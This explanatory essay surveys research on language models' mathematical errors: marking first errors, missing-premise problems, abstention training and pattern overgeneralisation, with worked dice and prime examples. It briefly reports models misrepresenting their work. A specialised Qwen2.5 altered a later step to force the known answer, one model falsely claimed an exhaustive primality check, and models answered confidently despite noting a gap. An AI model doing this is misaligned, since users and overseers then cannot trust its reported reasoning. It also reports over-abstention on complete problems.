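A marker has to decide which step to label before choosing the label. Most schemes use the first error, and *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an example. If a solver gets x = 2 where x should be 3, the later steps may follow correctly from x = 2 and still be wrong, so there is no good way to mark them. Zheng and colleagues asked their markers only for the position of the first error, not its type, because they considered deliberate classification intractable.

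Even locating the errors was difficult. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level mathematics, along with a reference solution. If the experts disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth were added, and the solution was discarded if no three agreed. About 30% of the solutions were discarded this way. Among the MATH solutions that were kept, the first three experts had all agreed on only 59% of those with errors, compared with 92% of those without. The experts also found errors in 94 of 500 MATH solutions that had right answers, a group that Yoshida and colleagues left out.

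One reason for disagreement is that a mistake may become visible only in a later step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a marker who checks each step against the previous ones can accept the step that introduced an error and reject a later one that only exposed it. They propose that markers also test whether each step is a sound basis for the next.

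Which step counts as the first error in the egg solution depends on the definition. Llama left out the 200 in its first step, but everything it wrote there was true. The prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) specifies the step where a key decision derailed the reasoning, which points to the first step. Yari and Koto want the earliest point at which the reasoning "irreversibly departs from a valid solution". That would be near the end, because Llama could have included the 200 at any time before it answered. A strict marker could choose the line in between, where Llama claimed that N − 1 must be at least 156.

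### Models as markers

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The simplest task is to say whether a solution contains a mistake. Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025), in *Exposing the Achilles’ Heel*, tested this on wrong solutions by small models and on correct solutions that they had altered by rule, for instance by swapping two numbers. GPT-4o scored 0.94 on the small models' solutions and 0.80 on the altered ones, on a scale where 1 means no missed mistakes and no false alarms. Singh and colleagues suggest that a small model's error spreads through several steps, so it is easier to notice than a single altered step.

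Singh and colleagues also report that o1, a stronger solver than GPT-4o on most of their problem sets, was worse at spotting the altered solutions. On grade-school problems it scored 0.70 against GPT-4o's 0.85. The gap may be partly an artefact of the alterations, because two of the six rules reorder the steps or delete one, and Singh and colleagues concede that these changes introduce no explicit error. A marker who can fill in a missing step has some reason to accept such a solution. On the small models' own mistakes, o1 and GPT-4o scored almost the same.

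Locating the first error is harder. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested six models on 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school word problems and a larger set for MATH problems. GPT-4o found the exact step in 54% of the grade-school solutions, and in 64% when it could see the reference solution. On the MATH problems, it found the step in 39% without the reference solution and 44% with it. Picking a step at random would have been right 18% of the time on the grade-school problems and 10% on the MATH problems.

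A reference solution is of limited use to the marker because it often takes a different approach from the solution being marked. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first write a corrected version of the faulty solution that kept the solver's approach. This helped most of the models, and raised GPT-4o's score to 49% on the MATH problems. But a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics did much worse with this method. It tended to leave the original error in place and then change a later step to force the known answer.

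A model's ability to solve a problem poorly predicted whether it could find the error in someone else's attempt, and the type of error mattered more. The models tended to place misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, but showed no such tendency when they misplaced calculation errors. Automatic labels could therefore undercount misunderstandings if the labeling model overlooks one at the start and blames a later step.

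Language models can also reject correct solutions that use unfamiliar methods. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked three open models to mark solutions of simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The usual first step is to subtract 2x from both sides. A roundabout but correct solution first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then 4x = −24 and x = −6. The models accepted more than 90% of the correct solutions in the usual form, but rejected 76% to 85% of the correct solutions that took an unusual route. The models were small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, and further training on unusual solutions fixed much of the problem in one of them.

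The largest current models are much better at locating errors. Before using Claude Opus 5.5 for this task, Theron tested it on 200 solutions from *ProcessBench*, giving it the reference solutions. It named the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and passed 97 of 100 sound ones. In a separate blind check by hand, Theron agreed with it on 28 of 30 solutions. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH part of the same benchmark without reference solutions. It scored 59 out of 100 on a measure that combines success on faulty and sound solutions, while o1-mini scored 89.

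Theron's test was favourable to Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark contains only solutions on which three experts could agree, which excluded the most disputable cases. The model also had to give only the position of each error, so the test doesn't show how consistently it would sort errors into the 21 classes.

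## Assumptions the problem never made

One of Boye and Moëll's fifty problems needs almost no mathematics, yet six of the eight models failed it. Set A contains n numbers, set B contains n + 1, and they share no numbers. The task is to find a way to build a sequence of 2n + 1 numbers that alternates between the two sets and starts and ends with a number from A, or to explain why none exists.

The sequence has n + 1 places for numbers from A and n places for numbers from B. The problem doesn't forbid repeats, so the solver can put the smallest number in A in every A place and the smallest number in B in every B place. If A is {1} and B is {2, 3}, the result is 1, 2, 1. This works whenever A has at least one member.

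The models that failed assumed they could use each number only once. Under that assumption, A has one number too few, so some models declared the task impossible and others offered methods that do not work. Invented conditions account for only 31 of the 634 labels in the classification of MATH errors, but here one was enough to make a trivial task impossible.

Only o3-mini's success is certain, and it is based on one attempt. The study's text lists o1 as the other successful model, but its table lists deepseek-r1.

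As a check, Boye and Moëll put a similar question in a different setting. The proportion of winning tickets in each of three lotteries is in the set {0.1, 0.05}, and the solver has to give an example of the three chances. With only two values for three lotteries, at least two must have the same chance. Most of the models solved this version, so they could reuse a member of a set when the story made it natural.

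Boye and Moëll suspect that the original problem resembles one in the training data in which each item can be picked only once. The lottery question fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because it differs from the original in having one set instead of two, definite numbers instead of n, and no invitation to explain why the task is impossible. A cleaner test would keep the original wording and add that numbers may repeat.

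### Mistake or fair reading

The models' reading has some merit. The two sets have 2n + 1 members between them, exactly the length of the sequence, which looks like a hint to use every number once. That would work if the sequence had to start and end in B. Solvers also reasonably expect the quantities in a problem to matter, and the sizes of the sets hardly matter if repeats are allowed.

But a sequence may repeat a term, and choosing a number from a set does not use it up. The models also claimed that no method existed, which requires a proof covering everything the problem allows. If one condition makes the whole task impossible, a solver should check whether that condition is in the text, and in this problem it isn't.

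So it was a mistake, though a milder one than offering {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} as a set that is not "progressive" when an example in the problem suggested otherwise. The safest reply to the two-set problem would be that the task is easy if numbers may repeat and impossible if they may not.

### Problems with nothing to calculate

In the two-set problem, the models added an unnecessary condition. Other problems, such as the one about the captain's age, have no answer unless the solver invents information. Another problem from the same 1980 French study asks for the age of a shepherd with 360 sheep and 10 dogs. Adding gives 370, subtracting gives 350, and dividing gives 36, the only plausible age of the three.

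Strohmaier and colleagues gave both problems to language models, as part of a set of 287 that they sorted into four types.

| Type | Problems | Example | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 213 | 36 cookies in 4 equal bags; how many in each? | The calculated result |
| Contextual | 27 | How many 1 m planks can Steve saw from 2.5 m planks? | One that takes the real situation into account |
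| Weird | 20 | A third of the world's 27 unicorns are in Scotland, and two thirds of those are female; how many is that? | Anything but a wrong calculation |
| Nonsensical | 27 | The captain's age | Declining, or adapting the problem sensibly |

Five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, each attempted every problem five times, producing 7,175 replies. One researcher coded all the replies by hand. A second independently coded 8% of them, and the two agreed closely (kappa = 0.84).

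o3's perfect record on the standard problems did not extend to the rest. On 39 problems from classic studies of schoolchildren, nearly all of them contextual or nonsensical, acceptable replies rose from 51.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 79.5% for o3 and 80.0% for GPT-5. The last step amounts to one more acceptable reply out of 195.

The nonsensical problems caused the most trouble. All five models declined to answer them about a third of the time, mostly when the question was plainly unrelated to the numbers, as in the captain's age problem. o3 calculated an answer from the given numbers in 29% of its attempts, and in another 16% it noted that the problem was odd but calculated an answer anyway. GPT-4.1 did this too when it found that a girl called Jill had −3 peaches, writing "which is unusual, but let's continue as per the math".

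Nine of the nonsensical problems came from a random sample of SVAMP, a collection that Strohmaier and colleagues had expected to contain only standard problems. The published percentages show that o3 did much worse on these nine than on the famous nonsensical problems. It gave 42 unacceptable replies to SVAMP problems, none of them to standard problems and at most nine to weird ones. It therefore failed in at least 33 of 45 attempts at the nonsensical SVAMP problems, compared with at most 35 of 90 attempts at the famous ones.

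Models may do better on the classic problems simply because the flaws are more obvious. But the captain's age problem has been in print since 1980, and a model trained on text about it can decline to answer without detecting the flaw. Success on famous examples is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect a flaw in a new problem.

### Whether the models make sense of the story

o3's results on the contextual problems are hard to reconcile with Strohmaier and colleagues' view that language models only translate directly. Direct translation gives a wrong answer to all of these problems, yet o3 took the real situation into account in 85% of its attempts. For example, when asked to continue a pattern of Christmas card sales past December, it replied that people stop buying the cards once Christmas is over.

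They explain such successes by saying that a model uses the context only when it cannot solve the problem without it. But they define a contextual problem as one that can be answered from the given numbers, though the answer is unrealistic. For example, a solver can calculate that four planks can be sawn into ten without making an arithmetic error. If o3 detected that the answer was unrealistic, it must have used something beyond the numbers.

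A better objection is that the models may have memorized the answers, since 20 of the 27 contextual problems come from studies published in the 1990s and have been discussed ever since. But memory doesn't explain everything, because the hardest contextual problem is just as old. A man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 m apart, but he only has 1.5 m pieces to tie together. How many does he need? Division gives eight, but the knots use up rope. Nine pieces total 13.5 m and need eight knots, so nine are enough only if each knot takes less than about 19 cm, not counting the rope needed to tie the ends to the poles. The five models made 25 attempts, and only one, by GPT-5, was right.

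The evidence supports the narrower claim that the models use their knowledge of the world unreliably. The prompt may be partly responsible. Each model first received the message "You're solving a mathematical word problem", which creates a situation similar to the classroom setting in which children stop using what they know. Strohmaier and colleagues chose this wording to match what a pupil would know about the task, and they think telling the models to check the real situation would probably raise the scores.

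### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Missing-premise problems can test this. Researchers remove a fact that the answer depends on from a complete problem, so they know the correct reply is to say "it depends" or ask for the missing fact. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) made 823 such problems from two collections of competition-style mathematics. In one, a robot moving at constant speed takes 2.5 hours to travel 1 km, and the solver must find the length of a hallway. The removed fact is that the robot crosses the hallway in 90 seconds, which makes the hallway 10 m long.

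DeepSeek-R1 did most of the rewriting and checking. Three doctoral students examined 128 of the incomplete problems, some of which were missing a question rather than a fact, and disagreed with DeepSeek-R1's assessment of five.

Five reasoning models from 2025 then received each problem in two forms. When they saw only the problem, they asked for the missing fact in 19% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. When the prompt also told them to ask if they needed information, the rate roughly doubled, to between 44% and 56%, but they still failed to ask in about half of cases. They asked about complete problems at most 8% of the time.

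Huang and colleagues could read the working of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus, so they examined cases where these two models answered without asking for the missing information. In 19% to 28% of these failures, the working included a statement that a question was needed, such as "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer," but the model still gave a definite answer. In about three quarters of the failures, the model tried to fill the gap by guessing what the problem meant. These attempts were often long. On the easier collection, o3-mini's working was up to 2.6 times as long on incomplete problems that it answered as on complete ones.

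The count of failures is probably somewhat too high. Huang and colleagues were looking for clarifying questions, so a reply that explained what was missing without asking for it could count as a failure. Some of the incomplete problems also have a defensible answer. In one, an army has five upper-class and ten lower-class soldiers, a battle requires "a force of 4 upper class soldiers", and the solver has to find how many different battalions the army can send. DeepSeek-R1's working settled on 5, the number of ways to choose four soldiers from five. If any number of lower-class soldiers may join them, there are 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 battalions. The first reading is much more natural, but Huang and colleagues present the response as a failure to ask.

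Another of their examples shows how much replies can differ. Someone asks how many 60 cm square tiles they need for a living room 6 m long.

| Model | Reply |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | Asked for the width |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 tiles along the length; 100 in total if the room is square, 50 if it is 3 m wide; asked for the width |
| Qwen3 | 100, on the stated assumption that the room is square |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10, after noting that the width was missing |
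| Claude 3.7 | 10 for the length, without mentioning the width |

Huang and colleagues credit only o3-mini with a request for the width, but Gemini's reply also includes one and gives the user something to work with in the meantime. Qwen3's assumption is poor, but the user can see and correct it. Claude's reply is the most likely to mislead, because ten tiles would cover only one row.

### From noticing to abstaining

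Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether models notice missing information and whether they abstain from answering. They tested two open reasoning models, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion. The questions came from mathematics, history, science and medicine, and each lacked something needed for a single answer. A language model judged whether the tested model recognised the gap in its working and whether it abstained in its final reply. These judgements agreed with those of human annotators on about 96% of a sample.

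Qwen3 noticed the gap in 52.9% of the questions but abstained on only 21.1%. DeepSeek noticed it in 45.3% and abstained on 18.6%. Qwen3 had therefore noticed the gap in 40% of the replies where it failed to abstain, and DeepSeek in 33%. These shares are higher than in Huang and colleagues' study, perhaps because noticing that something is missing is easier than concluding that one should ask.

Gu and colleagues then compared three remedies. The first was a prompt telling the model to check that it had all the necessary information before it reasoned. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. They rewarded the model for abstaining on incomplete questions and for solving complete ones. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to first list the given and missing information, then declare the question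 answerable or unanswerable. If it declared the question unanswerable, it had to stop and abstain.

| Remedy | Qwen3: noticed | Qwen3: abstained | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| Reward for abstaining | 69.4% | 63.6% | 64.7% | 52.7% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 88.7% | 88.5% |

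With Judge-Then-Solve, models abstained almost as often as they noticed a missing fact. But it did no better than the prompt at getting Qwen3 to notice missing facts, and Qwen3 still overlooked more than a quarter of them. The prompt alone tripled Qwen3's rate of abstention, so much of the original failure was not due to a lack of ability. The model could check for missing facts but usually did not, or did not act on what it found.

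*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that training on a single missing-premise example changed when a reasoning model abstains. The gain disappeared when the researchers restored the missing sentence and left the rest of the example unchanged. One example is unlikely to teach a model a new skill, so the training probably makes the model use one it already has.

Abstaining isn't always the most helpful reply. In an example from Gu and colleagues, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, and eats two slices herself. The solver has to say how many slices are left, but the problem doesn't give the number of slices in the pizza. The reply they present as correct explains that this number is missing and goes no further.

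A better reply is that 5s/12 − 2 slices are left if the pizza had s slices. If nobody cut a slice into smaller pieces, s must be divisible by both 3 and 4, so the pizza had 12 slices, or perhaps 24. "Three, if there were 12 slices" is therefore also a sensible reply that shows its assumption. Gu and colleagues' training would have discouraged both replies, because it treated any number or formula as a failure to abstain.

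### Training models to ask

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, based a training method on this difference. In one of their problems, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29. The original version gives 5 points for a correct answer and takes off 2 for a wrong one. If Olivia got c right, then 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so 7c = 49 and c = 7. The altered version leaves out the point values. If a correct answer gained 4 points and a wrong one lost 7, the same score would mean nine correct answers.

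Tong and colleagues assigned different rewards to five kinds of reply and used the same five categories to score models on a separate benchmark of 274 human-checked problems.

| Reply to the altered problem | Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the point values | 1.0 | 100 |
| Gives a formula, such as c = (29 + 10q)/(p + q) for a gain of p and a loss of q | 0.6 | 75 |
| Says that the number cannot be determined | 0.3 | 50 |
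| States an assumed scoring rule and gives a number | −0.3 | 25 |
| Gives a number without mentioning the gap | −1.0 | 0 |

Some of the guessing comes from reinforcement learning on complete problems, as the comparison models show. A version of Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 on the benchmark before this training. Training it only on complete problems, with a reward for right answers, raised its accuracy on GSM8K's school problems from 83.7% to 93.9% but lowered its benchmark score to 8.7. The larger Qwen3-14B's benchmark score fell from 29.2 to 5.3. These results support Strohmaier and colleagues' suspicion that models are tuned to standard problems, since a model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for questioning them. Llama3.1-8B was an exception, as its score rose slightly after the same kind of training, from 3.3 to 6.2.

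Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 when trained with the five-level reward on a set in which about 30% of the problems were incomplete, and 48.7 when trained to say "I don't know". Both scores are close to the 50 a model would get by abstaining on every problem, so the averages alone are weak evidence that it learned to ask. The training record is more informative, because it shows that abstention appeared early and that formulas and questions then gradually replaced some of it. The result for Qwen3-14B was also clearer, at 57.2 against 49.4.

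Another problem is hard to score for the same reason as the two-set sequence. In the original version, [n] is the sum of the positive factors of n, and the task is to find 11. Since [11] = 1 + 11 = 12, the answer is [12] = 28. The altered version defines [n] only for n below 10, so [11] is strictly undefined. Many people would suspect a misprint and answer 28, but a model that does so without comment scores zero. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that training and testing used the same categories, which favours their method over the others.

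GPT-5, without any of this training, scored 20.1, the best result among nine existing models but still below the 25 points for openly stating an assumption. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Strohmaier and colleagues tested a leading model newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, so their results do not show how often the models of late 2026 still guess.

### What the training costs

A model that learns to look for missing facts may start to find them even in complete problems. In Tong and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy fell modestly compared with training on complete problems alone. On GSM8K, it fell by 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.2 for Qwen3-14B and 2.7 for Llama3.1-8B. No model lost more than 1.6 points on MATH-500 or the AIME, a harder competition. Oddly, accuracy fell most on the easiest problems. This may be because GSM8K consists of everyday stories, which usually leave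 out some detail that a suspicious reader could consider missing.

The cost depends heavily on the share of incomplete problems in training, which Tong and colleagues varied in a shorter run with Qwen3-8B.

| Incomplete problems in training | Benchmark score | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Huang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model only on incomplete problems, and it then responded to every problem with a request for more information, even when nothing was missing. Training it on complete and incomplete problems together did not reduce its accuracy on the complete problems in the easier collection. It solved 73.4% of them, compared with 73.3% after training on complete problems alone. However, the mixed training set was about twice as large, and the extra examples may have offset some of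 the harm from training on incomplete problems.

Judge-Then-Solve cost more than it first appears. Gu and colleagues report that correctness on complete questions fell from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3 and from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek. But these figures seem to leave out the questions on which the model wrongly abstained. One variant in their results answered only 76.8% of the complete questions and still has a correctness of 89.0%, which would otherwise be impossible. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives the approximate share of all complete questions that each model solved:

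| Remedy | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% |
| Prompt | 93% | 89% |
| Reward for abstaining | 95% | 90% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88% | 80% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users leave something out. Suppose that failing to solve a complete question is as bad as failing to abstain on an incomplete one. Judge-Then-Solve is then better than no remedy if more than about one question in seven is incomplete, while the simple reward for abstaining is better than no remedy if more than about one in 18 is. Judge-Then-Solve beats that reward when more than about 21% of questions are incomplete for DeepSeek, and more than about 43% for Qwen3.

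Gu and colleagues argue that in medicine an invented answer can do more harm than a refusal, which would lower all of these thresholds. For a pupil doing ordinary homework, where nearly every problem is complete, refusals do more harm overall.

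## Patterns drawn from a few numbers or a familiar puzzle

People often start on a hard problem by working out a few small cases or recalling a similar problem. These are good ways to find a conjecture, but they don't prove it. On four of Boye and Moëll's fifty problems, solvers who stop there get the wrong answer. In two of them, the first few numbers suggest a false rule. The other two look like familiar questions but have different answers.

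### Thirty-seven dice

In the dice problem, the solver places dice on a table so that someone walking around it can see as few dots as possible. A single die should stand on its 6, which leaves 15 dots in view. Two dice should both stand on their 6s with their 5s pressed together, which leaves 20 in view. The smallest possible total for n dice is v(n). Given v(1) = 15, v(2) = 20 and v(3) = 26, the solver must find v(37).

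Mixtral, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o1-preview tried to fit a formula to the three given values. Boye and Moëll mention a quadratic as an example but do not print the models' results, so the calculation here is only an illustration. The values rise by 5 and then by 6. If each rise is one larger than the last, v(n) = (n² + 7n + 22)/2, and v(37) = 825. This is impossible, because a die has 21 dots and 37 dice have only 777. Each die also has a face against the table, so at most 37 × 20 = 740 dots can be visible.

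The formula fits the given values exactly, but a quadratic can fit any three values exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the rule continues. The number of visible dots per die should follow the opposite trend and fall as the block grows, because most faces in a large block are hidden.

o1 and Gemini did think about the dice, but they put them in a single row and then miscounted. In a row, each end die shows 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 dots. Each of the other 35 hides its 6 and two opposite sides, which always add up to 7, so it shows 8. The total is 300.

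A solid block is much better. If every die stands on its 6, a die inside the block shows only the 1 on top. A die along an edge can show 1 + 2 = 3, and a die at a corner 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A 6 × 6 square has 4 corner dice, 16 edge dice and 16 inner dice, so it shows 24 + 48 + 16 = 88 dots. In the answer key, the 37th die sits against a corner die, where it adds 10 dots and covers a 3, for a total of 95.

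o3-mini found the square but went wrong with the last die. deepseek-r1 gave essentially the same solution as the key after more than 22,000 tokens of working, and it was the only model to get credit for this problem.

### An arrangement that beats the answer key

The answer key is wrong. A 5 × 7 block has 4 corner dice, 16 edge dice and 15 inner dice, so its 35 dice show 24 + 48 + 15 = 87 dots. The other two dice go side by side against one of the long sides, flush with a corner. Each has two exposed sides and shows 6 dots, so they add 12 dots but cover a 3 on the corner die and a 2 on its neighbour. The total is 87 + 12 − 5 = 94.

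No single-layer arrangement shows fewer dots if the dice line up face to face. A die with one, two, three or four exposed sides shows at least 3, 6, 10 or 15 dots. A layer of 37 dice therefore shows at least 37 + 2s + c dots, where s is the number of exposed sides and c is the number of outward corners in the outline.

The number of exposed sides, s, is always even, and 24 sides can enclose at most 36 dice, so s is at least 26. Only a rectangle has as few as four outward corners. Since 37 is prime, the only rectangle is a single row, which has far more than 26 exposed sides. So an arrangement with 26 sides has at least five corners, and its total is at least 37 + 52 + 5 = 94. With 28 sides or more, the total is at least 37 + 56 + 4 = 97.

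If stacking is allowed, the number falls further. Three layers of 3 × 4 dice can show as few as 80 dots, because the dice in the lower layers can have their ones facing outwards. A 37th die on the table, against a corner of the stack, brings the total to 88.

| Arrangement of 37 dice | Visible dots |
|---|---|
| One row | 300 |
| 6 × 6 square and one die (the key) | 95 |
| 5 × 7 block and two dice | 94 |
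| Three layers of 3 × 4 and one die | 88 |

The problem does not rule out stacking. In another of the fifty problems, the goal is to arrange fifteen dice on a table so that as many as possible are completely hidden, which would be pointless without stacking.

So the teacher should have marked deepseek-r1's answer and solution wrong, and a model that had found 94 would have lost a mark it deserved. The answer key and deepseek-r1's solution both mistakenly rely on a plausible but unchecked generalisation, that the best arrangement of 37 dice contains the best arrangement of 36.

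A marker is likely to miss this kind of error because matching the key seems to confirm the solution. Markers can catch it by checking what the question requires. An answer to "what is the smallest number?" claims both that some arrangement reaches the number and that none goes below it. The key supports only the first claim. Most of the models similarly did only half the work on the cube problem.

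Ren and colleagues also found wrong answer keys when they had experts label 300 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. About 3% of the sampled problems had a wrong reference answer or an impossible statement. The experts did best when they redid the decisive step themselves. For example, one model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The automatic judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23 × 23 × 1,867.

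### Columns of primes

In the next problem, the solver writes the prime numbers in six columns. The first row is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, and the second row has the next six primes in reverse order, giving 37, 31, 29, 23, 19, 17. Later rows keep alternating direction. After each row, the solver adds up every column. The task is to find when the third column first has the largest sum, or explain why it never does.

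These are the sums after each of the first nine rows, with the largest in bold:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | **13** |
| 2 | **39** | 34 | 34 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 77 | 81 | 83 | 89 | **91** |
| 4 | **169** | 160 | 160 | 156 | 160 | 158 |
| 5 | 266 | 261 | 263 | 263 | 269 | **271** |
| 6 | **417** | 410 | 402 | 400 | 400 | 398 |
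| 7 | 574 | 573 | 569 | 573 | **579** | **579** |
| 8 | **797** | 784 | 768 | 770 | 772 | 770 |
| 9 | **1,024** | 1,013 | 1,001 | 1,009 | 1,013 | 1,021 |

All eight models wrongly concluded from the first few rows that the third column would never lead. It leads after row 83, by 2 over the second column, on totals of more than 130,000. The lead alternates between the two outer columns for the first six rows, and there seems to be a good reason for this, because the largest prime in each row always lands in one of them.

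The apparent reason is weak because the direction alternates, so each row largely cancels the advantage an outer column gained in the row before. The remaining difference depends on the irregular gaps between neighbouring primes. The pattern already fails at row 7, where two columns tie, and after row 9 the first column leads even though the sixth has just received the largest prime.

Boye and Moëll think a short program may be the only practical way to solve the problem, and no model tried to write one. But 83 rows contain only 498 primes, and a model that uses 22,000 tokens on a dice problem could in principle add them up in its working. A model that could neither write a program nor add up the primes should have replied that the third column does not lead in the rows it had checked, and that it had no proof for the rest.

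The set contains a similar problem whose correct answer is "never". The solver writes the powers of two in five columns, again alternating direction, and has to say when the second column first leads. Every power of two is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1. The column with the largest power so far therefore always leads, and that column is always the first or the fifth.

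o3-mini and deepseek-r1 solved this version properly. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 gave the right answer with a wrong solution. If they extended a pattern from the first rows, the habit that failed on the primes earned them a correct answer here. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that these models understood one problem and not the other.

### Rules that fit too easily

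The dice and the primes are single problems, but Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically how readily models find rules. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, they gave five models 724 series of five whole numbers each and asked them to describe the regularity in each series in one sentence. Some series had a simple rule, some had a simple rule with one term changed by 1, and some were random, such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. For the altered and random series, replying that the numbers were random also counted as a success. The table gives the success rates for three of the eight kinds of series.

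| Model | Equal steps | Equal steps, one term off by 1 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 16% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 63% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 57% | 43% |
| o3 | 100% | 52% | 52% |

The reasoning models (the last three rows) did much better, but even o3 described a false rule for about half of the random series. These rules did not fit the numbers the model was given.

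The wording "Please explain the regularity" probably made things worse, because it implies that there is one, and little in a model's training on solvable problems would lead it to reject that premise. Ishikawa and colleagues also used o3 to judge all the replies, including its own. They chose five numbers because four or fewer are easy to fit with a formula such as a cubic; the dice problem supplied only three.

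Newer models still settle quickly on a pattern. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on psychological experiments. In one game, players see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge whether another number is likely to follow it too. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, with the explanation that all the numbers are odd.

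The game has no correct answer, and "odd numbers" is a sensible guess. However, 15, 39 and 35 also fit a narrower rule, "products of two different odd primes" (3 × 5, 3 × 13 and 5 × 7), which excludes 41. Up to 100 there are 50 odd numbers and only 16 such products. If the three examples were drawn at random from the numbers that obey the rule, they would be about (50/16)³ ≈ 30 times as likely under the narrower rule. "Odd numbers" may still be the better guess because it is a much more natural rule, but a careful player would not be certain. *CogGym* picked this case because models and people disagreed sharply on it, so it does not show how often they disagree.

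### Small cases in olympiad proofs

Models also generalised from small cases on much harder problems. In spring 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* tested reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts independently marked the solutions to each problem. The best model scored about 30%. The experts reported that models often checked a pattern in small cases and then asserted that it held in general.

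In one example, the task was to prove that a polynomial has at least one non-real root if zero is not a root, no root is repeated, and every polynomial of a certain lower degree that divides it has at least one coefficient equal to zero. Google's Flash-Thinking assumed that all the roots were real, which is a good start, but then chose the roots 1, 2, 3 and so on. Multiplying out (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)… gives only non-zero coefficients, which contradicts the last condition. From this one case, the model concluded that no polynomial meeting the conditions could have only real roots.

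The model had shown this only for the roots it chose, which were an easy case because they were all positive. A polynomial with only positive roots has no zero coefficients, but one with both positive and negative roots can have them, as in (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1, which has no x term. A proof has to cover these polynomials too.

*Proof or Bluff?* points out that the habit may work well on problems that need only a numerical answer. For example, suppose we want the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, and the answer is C = 2. But this trial shows only that C cannot be larger than 2. To prove that 2 always works, we need to note that a + b − 2√(ab) = (√a − √b)², which is never negative. A model rewarded in training only for the final number gets no extra reward for including this proof.

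Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how much such gaps matter on 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems. One automatic judge checked the answer, and four others checked the steps for particular flaws, including drawing a general conclusion from toy cases. Across 29 models, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points when the steps also had to pass. o1's accuracy fell to 8%, and letting it write a longer solution made no difference. These drops reflect all four flaws, so they are only an upper limit on the effect of toy cases.

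These results are now out of date for olympiads. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models now perform strongly in difficult proof competitions, and its human judges for the 2026 USA olympiad found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models. Open models were often worse, and Qwen3.5's solutions frequently left out important details.

Models still guess from a few cases on harder problems. In one that Ren and colleagues studied, a model had to find a closed formula for a sequence that refers to itself. It listed 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and a few more terms, noticed that the tenth was 16, and guessed that the sequence consisted of the multiples of about 1.6, rounded down. It then tried the golden ratio, 1.618…, which fitted. This was a good guess, but other numbers close to the golden ratio would fit the same few terms.

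Ren and colleagues call this pattern guessing. It made up 3% to 10% of the shortcuts in the four models for which they give a breakdown. Formula guessing, in which a model assumes a type of formula and fits the constants, made up 32% to 62%. It would also cover the attempts to fit a quadratic to the dice. These percentages are rough, because their first automatic judge and the experts chose the same category for fewer than half of the shortcuts that both had flagged.

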